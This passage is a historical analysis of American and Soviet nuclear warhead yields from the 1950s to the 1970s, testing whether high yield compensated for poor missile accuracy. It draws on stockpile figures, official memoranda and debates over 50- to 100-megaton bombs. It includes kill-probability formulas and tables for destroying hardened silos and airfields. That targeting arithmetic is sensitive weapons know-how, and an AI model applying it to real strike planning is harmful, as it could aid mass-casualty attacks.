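Built to its original specification, Atlas would have been fairly effective against a factory. With a megaton warhead and the Teapot Committee's CEP, it would usually have missed the factory and wrecked the city around it. So besides relying on the higher yield, the committee had in effect accepted a different kind of target or a much lower standard of success. Time's *Missiles Away* described the same change to the public, saying that the ICBM no longer had to hit a one-mile "pickle barrel" because a megaton warhead would destroy a large city.

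RAND's report complicates this. By Gainor's account, Augenstein relaxed the required CEP only to 3,000 feet, at most a quarter of the committee's figure, although he had briefed its members in December and agreed with them on the weight of the warhead. At 3,000 feet, a 1-Mt warhead would have had a 0.97 chance of success against a soft factory. If Gainor has the number right, two expert groups drew very different conclusions about accuracy from the same forecast, so yield alone cannot have determined how much inaccuracy they accepted.

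The committee also had reasons to relax the accuracy requirement. Gardner chose members who he hoped could win over sceptical officers, and a demanding accuracy requirement was one of the sceptics' better arguments. Bair, an Air Force major, states in the thesis *An Examination of Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Development Within the United States* (2003) that Gardner stacked the committee. Von Neumann believed strongly in a Soviet threat and added a personal statement to the report expressing "grave concern" that the Soviet Union was ahead. These motives don't make the relaxed figure wrong, but it did come from people who wanted the missile built.

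### Whether a fission warhead would have been enough

York directed the Livermore weapons laboratory from 1952 and was one of von Neumann's advisers on missiles. In *Interview with Herbert York* (1986), recorded for the television history *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, he called the Air Force's accuracy requirement "much too tight" and said that the Air Force could have relaxed it anyway. In retrospect, he said, "we could have done it with the atomic bomb". At the time, however, those considering accuracy and weight concluded that the atomic bomb was not quite big enough, and the hydrogen bomb then ended the argument over how accurate the missile had to be.

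If York is right, the hydrogen bomb was less necessary to the ICBM than the usual account suggests. How well his argument holds depends on the yield of the fission warhead he had in mind. With 20 kt, the CEP could have roughly doubled, to 3,100 feet, and the missile would still have had a 0.9 chance of destroying an ordinary city building at the aim point, but at 2 nautical miles the chance drops to 0.14. With 500 kt, the yield of the largest fission bomb that the United States tested in November 1952, the chance at 2 nautical miles would have been 0.73, against 0.88 for 1 Mt, so York's point holds at that yield if the target was a city.

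A fission warhead would have had to be light as well as powerful, and two Air Force generals told Congress in 1956 that earlier warheads had been neither. One of them, Donald Putt, said that their weight, size and modest power had hindered rapid progress when work resumed in 1951. Going from 20 kt in 8,000 pounds to a megaton in less than a ton raised the yield-to-weight ratio at least 200 times. Convair thought it could build its giant missile, but Millikan's committee considered the company's prototype date of 1962 the earliest possible. The smaller Atlas went on alert in September 1959.

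Historians have disagreed about this for decades. Edmund Beard, in a study of the ICBM's development, called the supposed hydrogen bomb breakthrough a "false issue". He argued that light atomic warheads had looked feasible from 1948, and that when light hydrogen warheads arrived, the Air Staff found other reasons to resist the missile. In his view, the real change was political and came with the Eisenhower administration in 1953. Gainor replies that Beard overlooks the enormous difference in power between the two kinds of warhead, which allowed the Air Force to loosen its accuracy requirement. Gainor also argues that Truman's approval of the hydrogen bomb in 1950 did not assure success, because the design that worked dates from 1951.

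Gainor is more convincing about the timing, since the first recommendation to relax Atlas's accuracy came three weeks before Eisenhower took office. But Beard is right that a new warhead was not enough. Between 1951 and 1954, according to Bair, the Air Force spent about 26 million dollars on Atlas, against 226 million on Snark and 248 million on Navaho. The missile also needed a warhead casing that would survive re-entry, which became possible after the engineer H. Julian Allen showed in 1952 that a blunt shape would shed most of the heat.

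York named other motives for building ICBMs: the belief that the Soviet Union was building them, the prospect of Soviet air defences that could stop bombers, and the appeal of what technology had made possible. He thought the strategic motives had probably mattered most. The hydrogen bomb therefore removed a large obstacle for people who already had reasons to want the missile.

### What is left of the compensation view

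A defender of the compensation view can accept nearly all of this and still cite the Atlas warhead as an example. Bair argues that when a missile's accuracy is measured in miles, an atomic bomb powerful enough to be effective is too heavy for it to carry. Hydrogen weapons were light enough for rockets and had enough yield to compensate for the accuracy planned for the first ICBMs.

The table supports him, since few air forces would buy a missile with a 20-kt warhead and a CEP of 2 nautical miles. Once the Air Force had accepted such a CEP, it could not return to a small warhead without making the missile nearly useless. In this narrower sense inaccuracy did require high yield, but the Air Force had accepted the inaccuracy in the first place because high-yield warheads were available.

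The two Atlas specifications, 20 kt with a CEP of 1,500 feet in 1951 and a megaton with a CEP of 2 or 3 nautical miles in 1954, look like a trade between yield and accuracy. But they are weak evidence that the Air Force would have been content with a small warhead in 1954 if precise guidance had been available. Nobody could offer it a light megaton warhead in 1951, so we can infer little from its acceptance of 20 kt about what it would have chosen if both warheads had been available.

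Better evidence comes from what happened when guidance exceeded expectations. The chemist George Kistiakowsky had sat on the Teapot Committee and later led the White House's panel on ballistic missiles. About four years after the committee's report, he wrote to President Eisenhower's science adviser, in *Memorandum From Kistiakowsky to Killian*, that guidance had already done better than expected and that a CEP of less than a mile at 5,500 miles, counting guidance errors alone, was "within sight". Light megaton warheads, which experts had doubted four years earlier, were now a reality.

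Cutting the CEP from 2 nautical miles to one would have let the Air Force keep the same kill probabilities with an eighth of the yield, about 125 kt. Cutting it from 3 nautical miles to one would have reduced the yield needed to 37 kt. Kistiakowsky listed the better guidance and the megaton warheads side by side as good news, and did not propose using the better guidance to lower the yield. He valued Titan, the ICBM that followed Atlas, for its very large payload, which might be needed to carry devices for getting past missile defences.

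## The view that targets, air defences and politics set the yield

Kistiakowsky's lack of interest in smaller warheads is easier to understand if people wanted large explosions for reasons that had little to do with aim. Officers and officials gave several such reasons in the 1950s and early 1960s: a city covers a large area, some targets are very strong, the exact position of others is unknown, few bombers may survive to drop their bombs, and an enormous weapon may frighten an opponent. People raised all of these in the arguments over bombs of 50 to 100 Mt.

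### Strategic Air Command's request for 60 Mt

In a June 1956 study, Strategic Air Command set out the weapons it wanted for a war in 1959. It planned to destroy Soviet air power first (airfields, missile sites, headquarters and nuclear stockpiles) and then attack the rest of the Soviet economy. It assigned its highest yields to the first group to ensure damage and limit the number of flights. The National Security Archive, a research institute that published the study in 2015, gives yields of 1.7 to 9 Mt for those bombs and up to 160 kt for the second group.

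Poor aim cannot explain that difference. The command assumed a CEP of 3,000 feet for all its bombers, and its B-47s could carry bombs of both kinds. The same crews with the same aim would have dropped bombs more than ten times as powerful on an airfield as on a factory. The command also generally chose the smaller bombs for targets in the Soviet Union's East European allies, for political and psychological reasons, except at airfields.

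Accuracy did affect the yield needed once the command had decided how much damage it wanted, which for air-power targets was a 90 per cent chance of collapsing every building above ground. By RAND's 1952 figures, a bomber with a CEP of 3,000 feet would need about 530 kt for a 90 per cent chance against a soft factory and about 2.2 Mt against a hard one. With a CEP of 600 feet, which the command credited to fighters in clear weather, 4 kt and 18 kt would be enough. But those figures are for a single building at the aim point. An airfield can stretch for a mile or more, and an 18-kt bomb produces 20 psi out to only about a third of a mile. The command also wanted to crater the runways.

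The study also requested a 60-Mt bomb, which the command considered essential as a deterrent and for getting significant results "even with a greatly reduced force" after a Soviet surprise attack. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, LeMay, who led the command until 1957, argued that the bomb would be useful against hardened targets, would deter in its own right because the Soviet Union had large weapons, and could destroy targets that would otherwise take several smaller bombs. He did not mention poor aim, and he trusted his crews' accuracy.

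The claim that one bomb could do the work of several is correct within limits. By the 2/3 rule, a 60-Mt bomb covers as much area as three and a half 9-Mt bombs, though it has nearly seven times the yield of one of them. Using one large bomb therefore makes sense if bombers are scarce, but not if megatons are. It also works only where the targets are close together. A 60-Mt airburst would produce 5 psi out to about 16 miles, enough to reach several of the dozen airfields around Moscow, but the bomb would destroy silos that can withstand 300 psi only within about 1.6 miles.

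Civilians refused the request. *An unearthly spectacle* (Wellerstein, 2021), a history of very large bombs, describes how Thomas Murray of the Atomic Energy Commission asked President Eisenhower in 1957 whether such a weapon was necessary or moral. Eisenhower ordered a study, and officials from the Pentagon and the commission concluded that developing the bomb was probably "not appropriate", largely because they expected bad publicity. Eisenhower's limit on yields then kept the bomb out of the 1958 tests, which shows that politics could hold yields down as well as push them up.

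### The Soviet test of 50 Mt

By then the Soviet Union had built a bomb of 20 to 30 Mt but had not tested it. In 1955 Avraamiy Zavenyagin, a minister in the nuclear programme, proposed scaling up the new Soviet hydrogen bomb, and the larger version was ready by the autumn of 1956. Officials postponed the test because scientists could not predict the blast and fallout well enough. The programme later scrapped everything except the huge casing.

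Both countries stopped testing at the end of 1958, and in the summer of 1961 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, decided to start again. He told his weapon scientists at a meeting on 10 July. The physicist Andrei Sakharov objected that more tests were unnecessary, and Khrushchev angrily told him to keep out of politics. Somebody at the meeting proposed a 100-Mt bomb. Khrushchev seized on the idea and said that the bomb should hang over the capitalists "like a sword of Damocles".

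His reasons were mostly political. The crisis over Berlin was nearing its height, he thought the new American president was weak, and he had hardly any ICBMs that could threaten the United States. On 9 August, according to the Federation of American Scientists' page *UR-500*, he boasted in public of having bombs "more powerful than 100 megatons", although his designers had not finished one. The designers had motives of their own. Some had read speculation in the foreign press about even larger bombs and had come across the old casing in storage. Sakharov wanted to set a record so high that no more atmospheric tests would be needed.

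The team finished the bomb in about four months. They designed it for 100 Mt, but Sakharov had the test version built for half that yield to reduce the fallout. It weighed about 60,000 pounds, and a Tu-95 bomber carried it beneath the fuselage. Viktor Adamsky and Yuri Smirnov, who both worked on the design, described the test in the bulletin of the Cold War International History Project (1994). On 30 October 1961 the crew released the bomb from 10,500 metres over the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya. It fell by parachute to 4,000 metres and exploded when the aircraft was about 45 km away. The blast destroyed wooden houses hundreds of kilometres from the site.

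The Communist Party was holding its congress in Moscow at the time, and Khrushchev had told the delegates about the test in advance. The minister and the marshal who watched the explosion were also delegates. They sent Khrushchev a telegram reporting success and saying they were on their way back to the congress.

Wellerstein, who draws on the memoirs of Soviet weapon scientists, does not mention inaccuracy among the motives. The closest motive is the shortage of Soviet weapons that could reach the United States. A country with few carriers has some reason to increase the yield each one delivers, as LeMay argued for his own bombers, though Khrushchev seems to have cared more about appearing strong.

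Soviet engineers also used the superbomb to justify a rocket they wanted to build. RussianSpaceWeb's *Birth of Proton* recounts that Vladimir Chelomei's design bureau conceived the 500-ton UR-500 in the second half of 1961 and promised that it would carry a powerful nuclear warhead, to win the armed forces' support. Chelomei presented it to Khrushchev in February 1962 as a carrier for a 30-Mt warhead, and the government approved it that April. By September 1964 Khrushchev was having doubts about the cost, and after looking at a model of the underground launcher he asked whether the country was going to build communism or silos for the UR-500. The government dropped the missile in 1964 and 1965 but kept the rocket, now called Proton, for launching spacecraft.

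### The American debate over 50 to 100 Mt

The White House dismissed the Soviet test as a political act and said that the United States had decided years earlier that such bombs would not provide "an essential military capability". In private, officials were less sure. The Atomic Energy Commission had already asked its laboratories what building a 100-Mt bomb would require, and on 18 October its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, told Kennedy that one would weigh about 30,000 pounds. Early in 1962 a scientist at the Sandia laboratory, which engineers the non-nuclear parts of weapons, told colleagues that the armed forces would feel good with a few in the stockpile "even though no known targets justify such weapons".

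In February 1963 the Joint Chiefs recommended starting work on such a bomb at once. In March the Pentagon formally requested a bomb with "the maximum yield possible compatible with the B-52" that would need no further nuclear tests. The request set no minimum yield, as it would have if the purpose had been to make up for a particular CEP. The size of the bomb bay set the upper limit. Seaborg replied that the easiest choice was to enlarge the Mark 41, the biggest American bomb. The enlarged bomb would yield 50 Mt, perhaps as much as 65, weigh 35,000 pounds and barely fit into the aircraft.

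The background paper that Kaysen gave Kennedy on 20 May traces how the idea had changed over at least ten years. Planners first expected the bombs to be so heavy that only ships could deliver them. The bombs would have exploded near harbours, or out at sea to raise tidal waves or spread fallout. The Eisenhower administration then considered but rejected a bomb for high-flying aircraft. After Soviet defences against such aircraft improved, the Joint Chiefs wanted a "laydown" bomb, which comes to rest on the ground before it explodes, giving a low-flying bomber time to escape. Air defences had changed how the bomb would be delivered, but the paper gives no sign that they determined its yield.

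The Joint Chiefs asked for only a limited number of these bombs, for use against hard or imprecisely located targets and for their psychological and political effect. The paper also discussed exploding very large missile warheads above the atmosphere, where a defender could not easily tell them from decoys. But existing and planned American rockets could not lift warheads that large, so the paper concluded that there was no need to develop them unless the government ordered a bigger rocket.

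Kaysen described the Atomic Energy Commission as "cool" towards the project. Seaborg had warned that it would take far more effort than any weapon the commission had yet produced, and he wanted the president to decide. The Pentagon had tried to get Seaborg to sign a joint letter to Kennedy proposing the bomb, but he had the question sent to the White House for study first. William Foster, who ran the American disarmament agency, also urged caution, because news of the work could damage the test-ban negotiations. On 21 May, Kennedy ordered a study.

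The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that August banning tests in the atmosphere, and testing 50 Mt underground was impractical. LeMay, by then chief of staff of the Air Force, told senators that he still wanted a bomb of more than 50 Mt, which the Air Force had first requested in 1954, according to NZPA-Reuter's *S.A.C. Head Against Test-Ban Treaty*. McNamara told the senators that the United States could develop a 50 to 60 Mt bomb for the B-52 without any tests but did not need one. He also argued, Time reported, that very large missiles were poor weapons for retaliation because they were harder and more expensive to protect, hide or move. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, and Herbert York also argued against the 100 Mt bomb.

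By the following spring even the Joint Chiefs had stopped asking for the B-52 bomb. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1964) wrote to McNamara that the money would be better spent on research towards lighter and still more powerful weapons. They did not want the country to accept a ceiling on yield indefinitely. Soon afterwards McGeorge Bundy, in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs*, told President Johnson that the Pentagon and the commission both advised against the bomb and against a very large warhead for existing missiles. A B-52 could already carry two large bombs from the stockpile, and a single larger one was not worth the expense.

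The censored memorandum omits the yields, but its advice was reasonable under the 2/3 rule. The biggest American bomb in 1963 was about 23 Mt, and a congressman had revealed in October 1961 that a B-52 could carry two bombs of about that size. Two 23-Mt bombs cover the same area as one of 65 Mt, the most that Seaborg thought an enlarged Mark 41 might yield, so the new bomb would at best have matched what the aircraft could already do. The two options also have the same kill probability against a single hard target, provided that the two smaller bombs' aiming errors are independent.

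Work on a giant bomb continued under another justification. *The possibility of bigger bangs* (Wellerstein, 2021) quotes an entry from Seaborg's journal, dated about February 1964. The Joint Chiefs had drafted a letter asking the president to approve test drops of a giant dummy bomb because the stockpile needed such a weapon. A Pentagon official named Howard rewrote the letter because he thought that "a good case for an offensive weapon was not made". His version justified the project by what a live test could reveal about the effects of such a bomb on the United States. Crews practised with the casings for years, in case the Soviet Union broke the treaty.

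### Which of these reasons are inaccuracy under another name

The yield needed to destroy a hardened target depends partly on accuracy. A bomber with a CEP of 3,000 feet would have needed roughly 11 to 17 Mt for a 90 per cent chance of destroying a 300-psi silo, which the 23-Mt bomb already exceeded. Against the 3,500-psi targets in Kaysen's paper, it would have needed well over 100 Mt. The number of such targets also affected orders for other bombs. In the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Attack of Hardened Targets In FY 1966* (1963), a memorandum on "hard" and "super hard" targets, their chairman asked for a new study of how many 9-Mt Mark 53 bombs the country needed. With near-perfect aim, far smaller weapons would have destroyed any of these silos, so they also fit the view that high yield compensated for inaccuracy.

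Inaccurate delivery is a weaker explanation for the high yields meant for targets deep underground. Strategic Air Command wanted its 60-Mt bomb partly to break open command posts inside mountains, like the one the United States was building at Raven Rock in Pennsylvania. A small bomb may leave a bunker deep inside a mountain intact even if it lands exactly on top.

The Joint Chiefs' point about imprecisely located targets comes closest to the compensation view. A weapon can miss because it lands away from its aim point or because the aim point is in the wrong place. Target-location error is the distance between where a target is believed to be and where it is. If the two kinds of error are independent and both follow the normal distribution, their squares add, which gives

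total error = √(CEP² + L²)

where L is the radius around the supposed position within which the target really lies half the time. The total takes the place of CEP in the formula for kill probability. If L is one mile, the chances against a 300-psi silo are:

| Aiming CEP | Total error | 1.2 Mt | 9 Mt | 100 Mt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mile | 1.41 miles | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| ½ mile | 1.12 miles | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.87 |
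| ¼ mile | 1.03 miles | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.91 |
| zero | 1.00 mile | 0.12 | 0.39 | 0.92 |

Even with perfect guidance, the 9-Mt warhead has only a 0.39 chance of destroying the silo. If the attacker knew exactly where the silo was, the chance would be 0.87 with a CEP of half a mile. Improving the CEP from a quarter of a mile to zero gains almost nothing, because nearly all the remaining error comes from the map. More yield helps in every row, and it compensates for guidance and map errors in the same way.

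Location error is therefore a kind of inaccuracy, but correcting it takes better maps or reconnaissance, not better guidance. If uncertainty about position was the main reason for high yields, yields should have fallen when intelligence improved, whether or not missiles became more accurate. The problem was common enough to affect plans. Of the 3,400 aim points in the 1956 study, 1,055 were provisional, either because the command expected the targets to exist by 1959 or because it had not yet located them precisely. A planner who knows roughly how uncertain a position is can also spread several smaller bombs over the area, which covers more ground per megaton than one large bomb.

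Losses to air defences are a separate problem from inaccuracy, because a bomber that is shot down fails however well its crew can aim. They are also a weaker reason for giant bombs than they seem. If half the bombers are lost, the attack loses half its bombs, whatever their size. Heavy losses are a reason to load each aircraft with as much destructive power as possible, but two 23-Mt bombs provide more of it than one 50-Mt bomb. The single bomb has an advantage when a crew can expect to reach only one target before being shot down. For missile defences, McNamara reached the opposite conclusion to LeMay's, that many smaller warheads would overwhelm the defenders.

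The size of cities would be a reason for high yield even if aim were perfect. It explains why an arsenal's total megatonnage might stay high as guidance improves, but not why a government would put that megatonnage into a few huge bombs.

Prestige is also unrelated to accuracy. It explains much about the Soviet test, but much less about the ordinary megaton weapons that made up most of the arsenals. A yield can impress an opponent only if the opponent knows about it, and the United States has never officially declassified the exact yield of the Mark 41. The public learned the approximate figure from the congressman, who disclosed it a few days before the Soviet test to reassure Americans and their allies.

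## Why American megatonnage fell before missiles became precise

Official figures for the American stockpile show that most of the fall in yields came before accuracy improved, and on bombs carried by aircraft. The compensation view predicts that yields would fall afterward, on the weapons that had become more accurate.

### What the yearly figures show

The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993) lists the combined yield of all American weapons for each year from 1945, and their number up to 1961. The NNSA, the agency that now maintains the warheads, has published the numbers for later years. Dividing yield by number gives the average. (From 1962 the two sets may refer to different months, so the later averages are approximate.)

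| Year | Weapons | Total yield (Mt) | Average yield (Mt) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1953 | 1,169 | 73 | 0.06 |
| 1955 | 2,422 | 2,880 | 1.19 |
| 1957 | 5,543 | 17,546 | 3.17 |
| 1960 | 18,638 | 20,491 | 1.10 |
| 1961 | 22,229 | 10,948 | 0.49 |
| 1964 | 29,463 | 16,944 | 0.58 |
| 1967 | 31,255 | 12,786 | 0.41 |
| 1970 | 26,008 | 9,695 | 0.37 |
| 1976 | 25,914 | 5,936 | 0.23 |
| 1990 | 21,392 | 4,519 | 0.21 |

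Average yield peaked in 1957 and total megatonnage in 1960. Between those years the United States added about 13,100 weapons but only 2,945 Mt, or roughly 225 kt for each extra weapon. Many of the new weapons were for jobs that had never required megaton yields. *History of the Nuclear Stockpile*, by Norris, Cochran and Arkin, reports that the country eventually built some 7,000 warheads for air-defence missiles alone. Nuclear Weapon Archive, a private researcher's website, lists 3,150 warheads of 1.7 kt for Genie, a rocket that fighters would have fired at Soviet bombers. All were built by May 1960, and their combined yield was 5.4 Mt, less than that of a single large bomb. Without them the average for 1960 would have been 1.32 Mt instead of 1.10. The early fall in the average is therefore poor evidence that any particular weapon was getting smaller.

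The next year's fall was real. In 1961 total yield dropped by 9,543 Mt, or 47 per cent, although the number of weapons rose by about 3,600. Norris and his co-authors trace the drop to one type of bomb, the Mark 36, which the Air Force retired between August 1961 and January 1962. The Nuclear Weapon Archive gives 940 bombs of 9 to 10 Mt, which makes 8,460 to 9,400 Mt and accounts for nearly all of it. (Norris and his co-authors say that "some 2 or 3 percent" of the warheads held half the megatonnage. That is too low, since 940 is 5 per cent of the 1960 stockpile.)

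According to the archive, the Air Force replaced the Mark 36 with the Mark 41, which weighed 10,500 pounds instead of 17,500 and had more than twice the yield. Better aim does not explain this choice, since planners who needed less yield would hardly have ordered a more powerful bomb.

Megatonnage then rose again, by about 6,000 Mt between 1961 and 1964. Norris and his co-authors attribute the rise mainly to thousands of weapons of the Mark 28 family, with yields up to 1.45 Mt, and hundreds of 9-Mt Mark 53s. Some of the Mark 53s were warheads for the Titan II missile, so the growing missile force was adding to the total.

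Outside estimates for individual weapons need care. According to the government fact sheet *Proposed Declassification of the Yields of Retired Nuclear Weapons*, the Pentagon agreed to release yearly totals only if they did not reveal any single weapon's yield. Some estimates are too high to fit those totals. The 1,600 bombs of 24 Mt that Time counted in 1963 would have come to 38,400 Mt, more than twice the official total for that year. The archive's figures for the Mark 41 are also too high. It lists 500 bombs of 25 Mt, all made by June 1962, which would have left about 325 Mt of that year's official total for the other 25,000 weapons. Either the United States built fewer Mark 41s, or many had a much lower yield.

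After 1964 the total fell almost every year. In the first half of 1965 the Air Force retired the 3.75-Mt warheads on its later Atlas missiles and its Titan I missiles. The archive lists 180 of them, or 675 Mt, more than a third of the fall in 1965. By the end of 1966 the Air Force had also retired the last of 700 Mark 39 bombs, of 3 to 4 Mt each.

Missiles were still inaccurate through most of the decline. The United States had no ICBM in service in 1957. Atlas went on alert in 1959 with a CEP of about 1.8 km, and the first Minuteman was still some months away when the last Mark 36 bombs left service. In 1964 Herbert York and Jerome Wiesner wrote that the blast radius against hard targets was about the same size as the CEP, or smaller. A 1.2-Mt warhead had a lethal radius of 0.43 miles against a 300-psi silo. If their statement held in that case, the CEP was roughly half a mile or more, and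 the warhead had at best an even chance of destroying the silo.

Nine-tenths of the fall in average yield between 1957 and 1976 had happened by 1961. Total yield took longer to fall, but three-quarters of its decline between 1960 and 1976 had happened by 1970, the year the Air Force began to deploy missiles that could send several warheads to separate targets.

### The argument for many small missiles

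In *National Security and the Nuclear Test Ban*, Wiesner and York (1964) gave a different explanation for why the United States had bought small missiles, as part of their argument that it did not need 100-Mt bombs.

Wiesner and York argued that each side has to assume the other may strike first, so it needs enough missiles to have some left after the heaviest surprise attack. It can harden them, hide them, move them, or build more than the attacker can destroy. Wiesner and York thought that building more was the simplest and most certain of these methods.

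A fixed budget forces a choice between more missiles and larger ones. For missiles of otherwise identical design, cost is roughly proportional to weight. Bulkier missiles also need more expensive silos and submarine space, but some equipment and operating costs hardly change with size. Wiesner and York therefore estimated that the cost of a missile ready to fire rises somewhat more slowly than its size.

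A warhead's yield rises roughly in proportion to its weight, but its blast radius rises only as the cube root of yield. Its effect on a hard target therefore grows more slowly than its weight. Against soft targets even small bombs are "completely effective", so extra yield gains nothing. A government that spends the same money on more, smaller missiles therefore gets a more effective force.

The kill-probability formula confirms this and shows the size of the advantage. One missile with a 9.6-Mt warhead weighs about the same as eight missiles with 1.2 Mt each, and its warhead has twice the lethal radius of a smaller one. If every missile has a CEP of one mile, the large one has a 0.40 chance of destroying a 300-psi silo, while the eight small ones together have a 0.64 chance if their misses are independent. Four small missiles would match the large one, so small missiles are the better buy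 if the large one costs more than four times as much as a small one.

That break-even point is the same at every CEP. Halving the CEP multiplies the exponent in the formula by four for both forces, which leaves their ranking unchanged. So, on these assumptions, the case for small missiles didn't depend on better accuracy.

Reliability strengthens it. Wiesner and York gave a separate formula for soft targets, which any missile that works will destroy. If each missile works with probability r, the chance that at least one of N missiles succeeds is

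P = 1 − (1 − r)^N

At a reliability of 0.8, one missile has a 0.8 chance, whatever its yield, and two have 0.96.

According to Wiesner and York, this reasoning had guided American missile policy for some years. Eisenhower's administration could build the large liquid-fuelled Atlas and Titan or the small solid-fuelled Minuteman and Polaris, and it decided to produce many more of the small ones. Kennedy's administration reviewed the decision independently and raised the proportion of small missiles further. The purchases fit that account. Norris (2013), in *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*, counts 381 Atlas and 286 Titan missiles against 2,433 Minuteman and 1,092 Polaris, although the Minuteman figure includes versions from the 1970s.

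Wiesner and York were defending the test ban, so it suited them to show that very large warheads were a poor investment. They were also unusually well placed to know, since York had run the Pentagon's research under Eisenhower and Wiesner had advised Kennedy. Their account leaves out other advantages of the small missiles. These used solid fuel, which stays in the rocket ready to fire, and a Titan was too big for a submarine. The bombers' arsenal was also shrinking. Cochran, Arkin and Hoenig (1984), in *Nuclear Weapons Databook*, explain that the United States could keep fewer bombers, with their larger bombs, because it had many missiles, each with a single lower-yield warhead, that would survive an attack.

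### One warhead of 1.5 Mt or three of 250 kt

Designers could apply the same logic to a single missile. According to a December 1962 table of American and Soviet weapons, attached to the CIA briefing for the Joint Chiefs, a Minuteman with a payload of 750 pounds could carry either one 1.5 Mt warhead or three 250 kt warheads.

In plain megatons the three small warheads look like a bad bargain, because they add up to 0.75 Mt, half the yield of the single one. Equivalent megatonnage, which counts each warhead as its yield in megatons to the power 2/3, gives a fairer comparison for soft targets:

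- one 1.5-Mt warhead: 1.5^(2/3) = 1.31
- three 250-kt warheads: 3 × 0.25^(2/3) = 3 × 0.397 = 1.19

The three 250-kt warheads have about 91 per cent of the equivalent megatonnage of the single 1.5-Mt warhead. They could also cover a long, irregular city better than one warhead or, if the missile could aim them separately, destroy three airfields. If a 1-Mt airburst produces 5 psi out to roughly four miles, a 250-kt warhead has a lethal radius of about 2.5 miles against an airfield and, with a CEP of one mile, a kill probability of 0.99. The 1.5-Mt warhead is practically certain to succeed, but against only one airfield.

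The same table lists a more extreme choice for a future Titan II with a payload of 8,500 pounds, which could have carried either a single warhead of 20 to 40 Mt or fifteen of 250 kt. Together, the fifteen would have had 9 to 19 per cent of the single warhead's yield but 51 to 81 per cent of its equivalent megatonnage.

The Navy made a similar trade with Polaris. One early version carried a single 1.2-Mt warhead 1,200 nautical miles, while the A-3 carried three 200-kt warheads 2,500 nautical miles. The A-3 had half the total yield but, again, 91 per cent of the equivalent megatonnage, at more than twice the range. Its three warheads fell around a single target and could not be aimed at different ones, so the Navy did not need a precise missile to benefit from them.

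The 940 retired Mark 36 bombs contained nearly half of all American megatons, but only about 4,100 to 4,400 equivalent megatons. The archive lists a production run of 4,500 for the Mark 28 bomb. If all of those had been the 1.1-Mt version, they would have had about 4,800 equivalent megatons, slightly more than the Mark 36s, from roughly half the megatons. Many had lower yields, but the comparison shows how an arsenal could lose thousands of megatons without losing much of its power to destroy cities and airfields.

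### Weight limits, lighter warheads and the test ban

A small missile also limits the yield of its warhead. Minuteman could carry 550 to 750 pounds, and American designers could get about 2 kt per pound out of a 600-pound warhead, or 1.2 Mt. The 9-Mt warhead on Titan II weighed about 6,200 pounds, so Minuteman's designers could not have used one that size to compensate for inaccuracy, however large the misses they expected. Polaris, which could carry about 720 to 800 pounds, had much the same limit.

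Warheads did yield more per pound in these years. According to CIA figures, the tests of 1961 and 1962 raised American yields from 1.0 to 2.5 kt per pound for warheads of about 2,000 pounds, and from 0.1 to 1.0 for those of about 100 pounds. The ratio stayed at 2.3 for 10,000-pound warheads. The gains in lighter warheads were most useful to small missiles.

A better yield-to-weight ratio does not lower yields by itself, because designers can use it to put more yield into the same weight, as they did at first. The Polaris entry in the 1962 table goes from 500 kt to 1.2 Mt while the weight stays at 717 pounds. Yields fall only when someone prefers several lighter warheads, or a longer range, to one powerful warhead. Wellerstein (2013), in *Kilotons per kilogram*, finds that every American weapon of more than 100 kt but under 1 Mt that weighed less than 1,000 kg dates from after 1962. He plotted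 only the highest yield of each type, which leaves out the first Polaris warhead, dated by the archive to 1960 and listed at 600 kt and about 720 pounds. Still, his date fits the appearance of the three-warhead options.

Fallout had less effect on the stockpile than on testing. Wiesner and York gave contamination from tests as a reason for the test ban, writing that it had been approaching a tenth of natural background radiation and had alarmed many biologists. Neither they nor the histories of the stockpile say that fallout led the services to want smaller weapons. The laboratories dealt with fallout partly by making "clean" versions of the Mark 36, Mark 41 and Mark 53, which were meant to produce less of it but were still very large bombs.

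The test ban cannot have caused the 1961 drop, because governments signed it two years later. Megatonnage rose in the year after the signing. The United States could also still develop large warheads under the treaty. The CIA told the Joint Chiefs that the United States had developed Minuteman's megaton warheads by scaling up from underground tests of perhaps 200 kt, which the treaty still allowed.

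The ban on atmospheric tests may have stopped missile yields from going higher, but it was probably not the main constraint. The 1962 table shows that another series of tests might have raised yields by 50 per cent, from 1.5 to 2.25 Mt for both Minuteman and Polaris and from 10 to 15 Mt for Titan II. Such gains were harder to get without tests in the atmosphere. But the Air Force did not use all the yield already available. According to Cochran and his co-authors, Minuteman II still carried 1.2 Mt in 1983, although the tests of 1961 and 1962 had made 1.5 Mt possible.

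### What accuracy still decided

A defender of the compensation view can point out that nearly all of this concerns soft targets. On this view, accuracy decided whether small warheads could replace large ones against silos at all.

The Minuteman options show how much depends on it. The table below scales the CIA's lethal radius for a 300-psi silo to each yield. The last column gives the average number of silos destroyed when each of the three warheads is aimed at a different silo.

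| CEP | One 1.5-Mt warhead at one silo | Three 250-kt warheads at one silo | Three 250-kt warheads at three silos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mile | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| ½ mile | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| ¼ mile | 0.91 | 0.88 | 1.54 |
| ⅛ mile | above 0.99 | above 0.99 | 2.83 |

At a CEP of one mile, splitting the payload gains nothing against silos. At half a mile, about the best accuracy that Wiesner and York's remark allows for 1964, the gain is tiny. At an eighth of a mile, a missile with a split payload destroys nearly three silos instead of one. That matters a great deal to a country attacking missiles, because if it uses several missiles on each silo, it runs out before the defender does. The eight small missiles that did better than one large one earlier in this section would still have been a poor use of eight missiles if the silo held only one.

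Earlier improvements in accuracy mattered for soft targets too. With a CEP of three miles, close to the loosest figure that the Teapot Committee had accepted for Atlas, a 250-kt warhead has a 0.39 chance of destroying an airfield and a 1.5-Mt warhead has a 0.80 chance. At one mile, both are nearly certain to destroy it. By the early 1960s, CEPs had fallen far enough below what planners expected in 1954 to make small warheads acceptable for airfields and cities, where a CEP of about a mile was enough.

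Norris and his co-authors go further and say that better guidance allowed both multiple warheads and lower yields. The table supports this for warheads meant for silos. The United States also kept its 9-Mt warheads on Titan II into the 1980s, long after it had retired most of its other multimegaton weapons, as one would expect if the hardest targets were the last to be assigned to smaller warheads.

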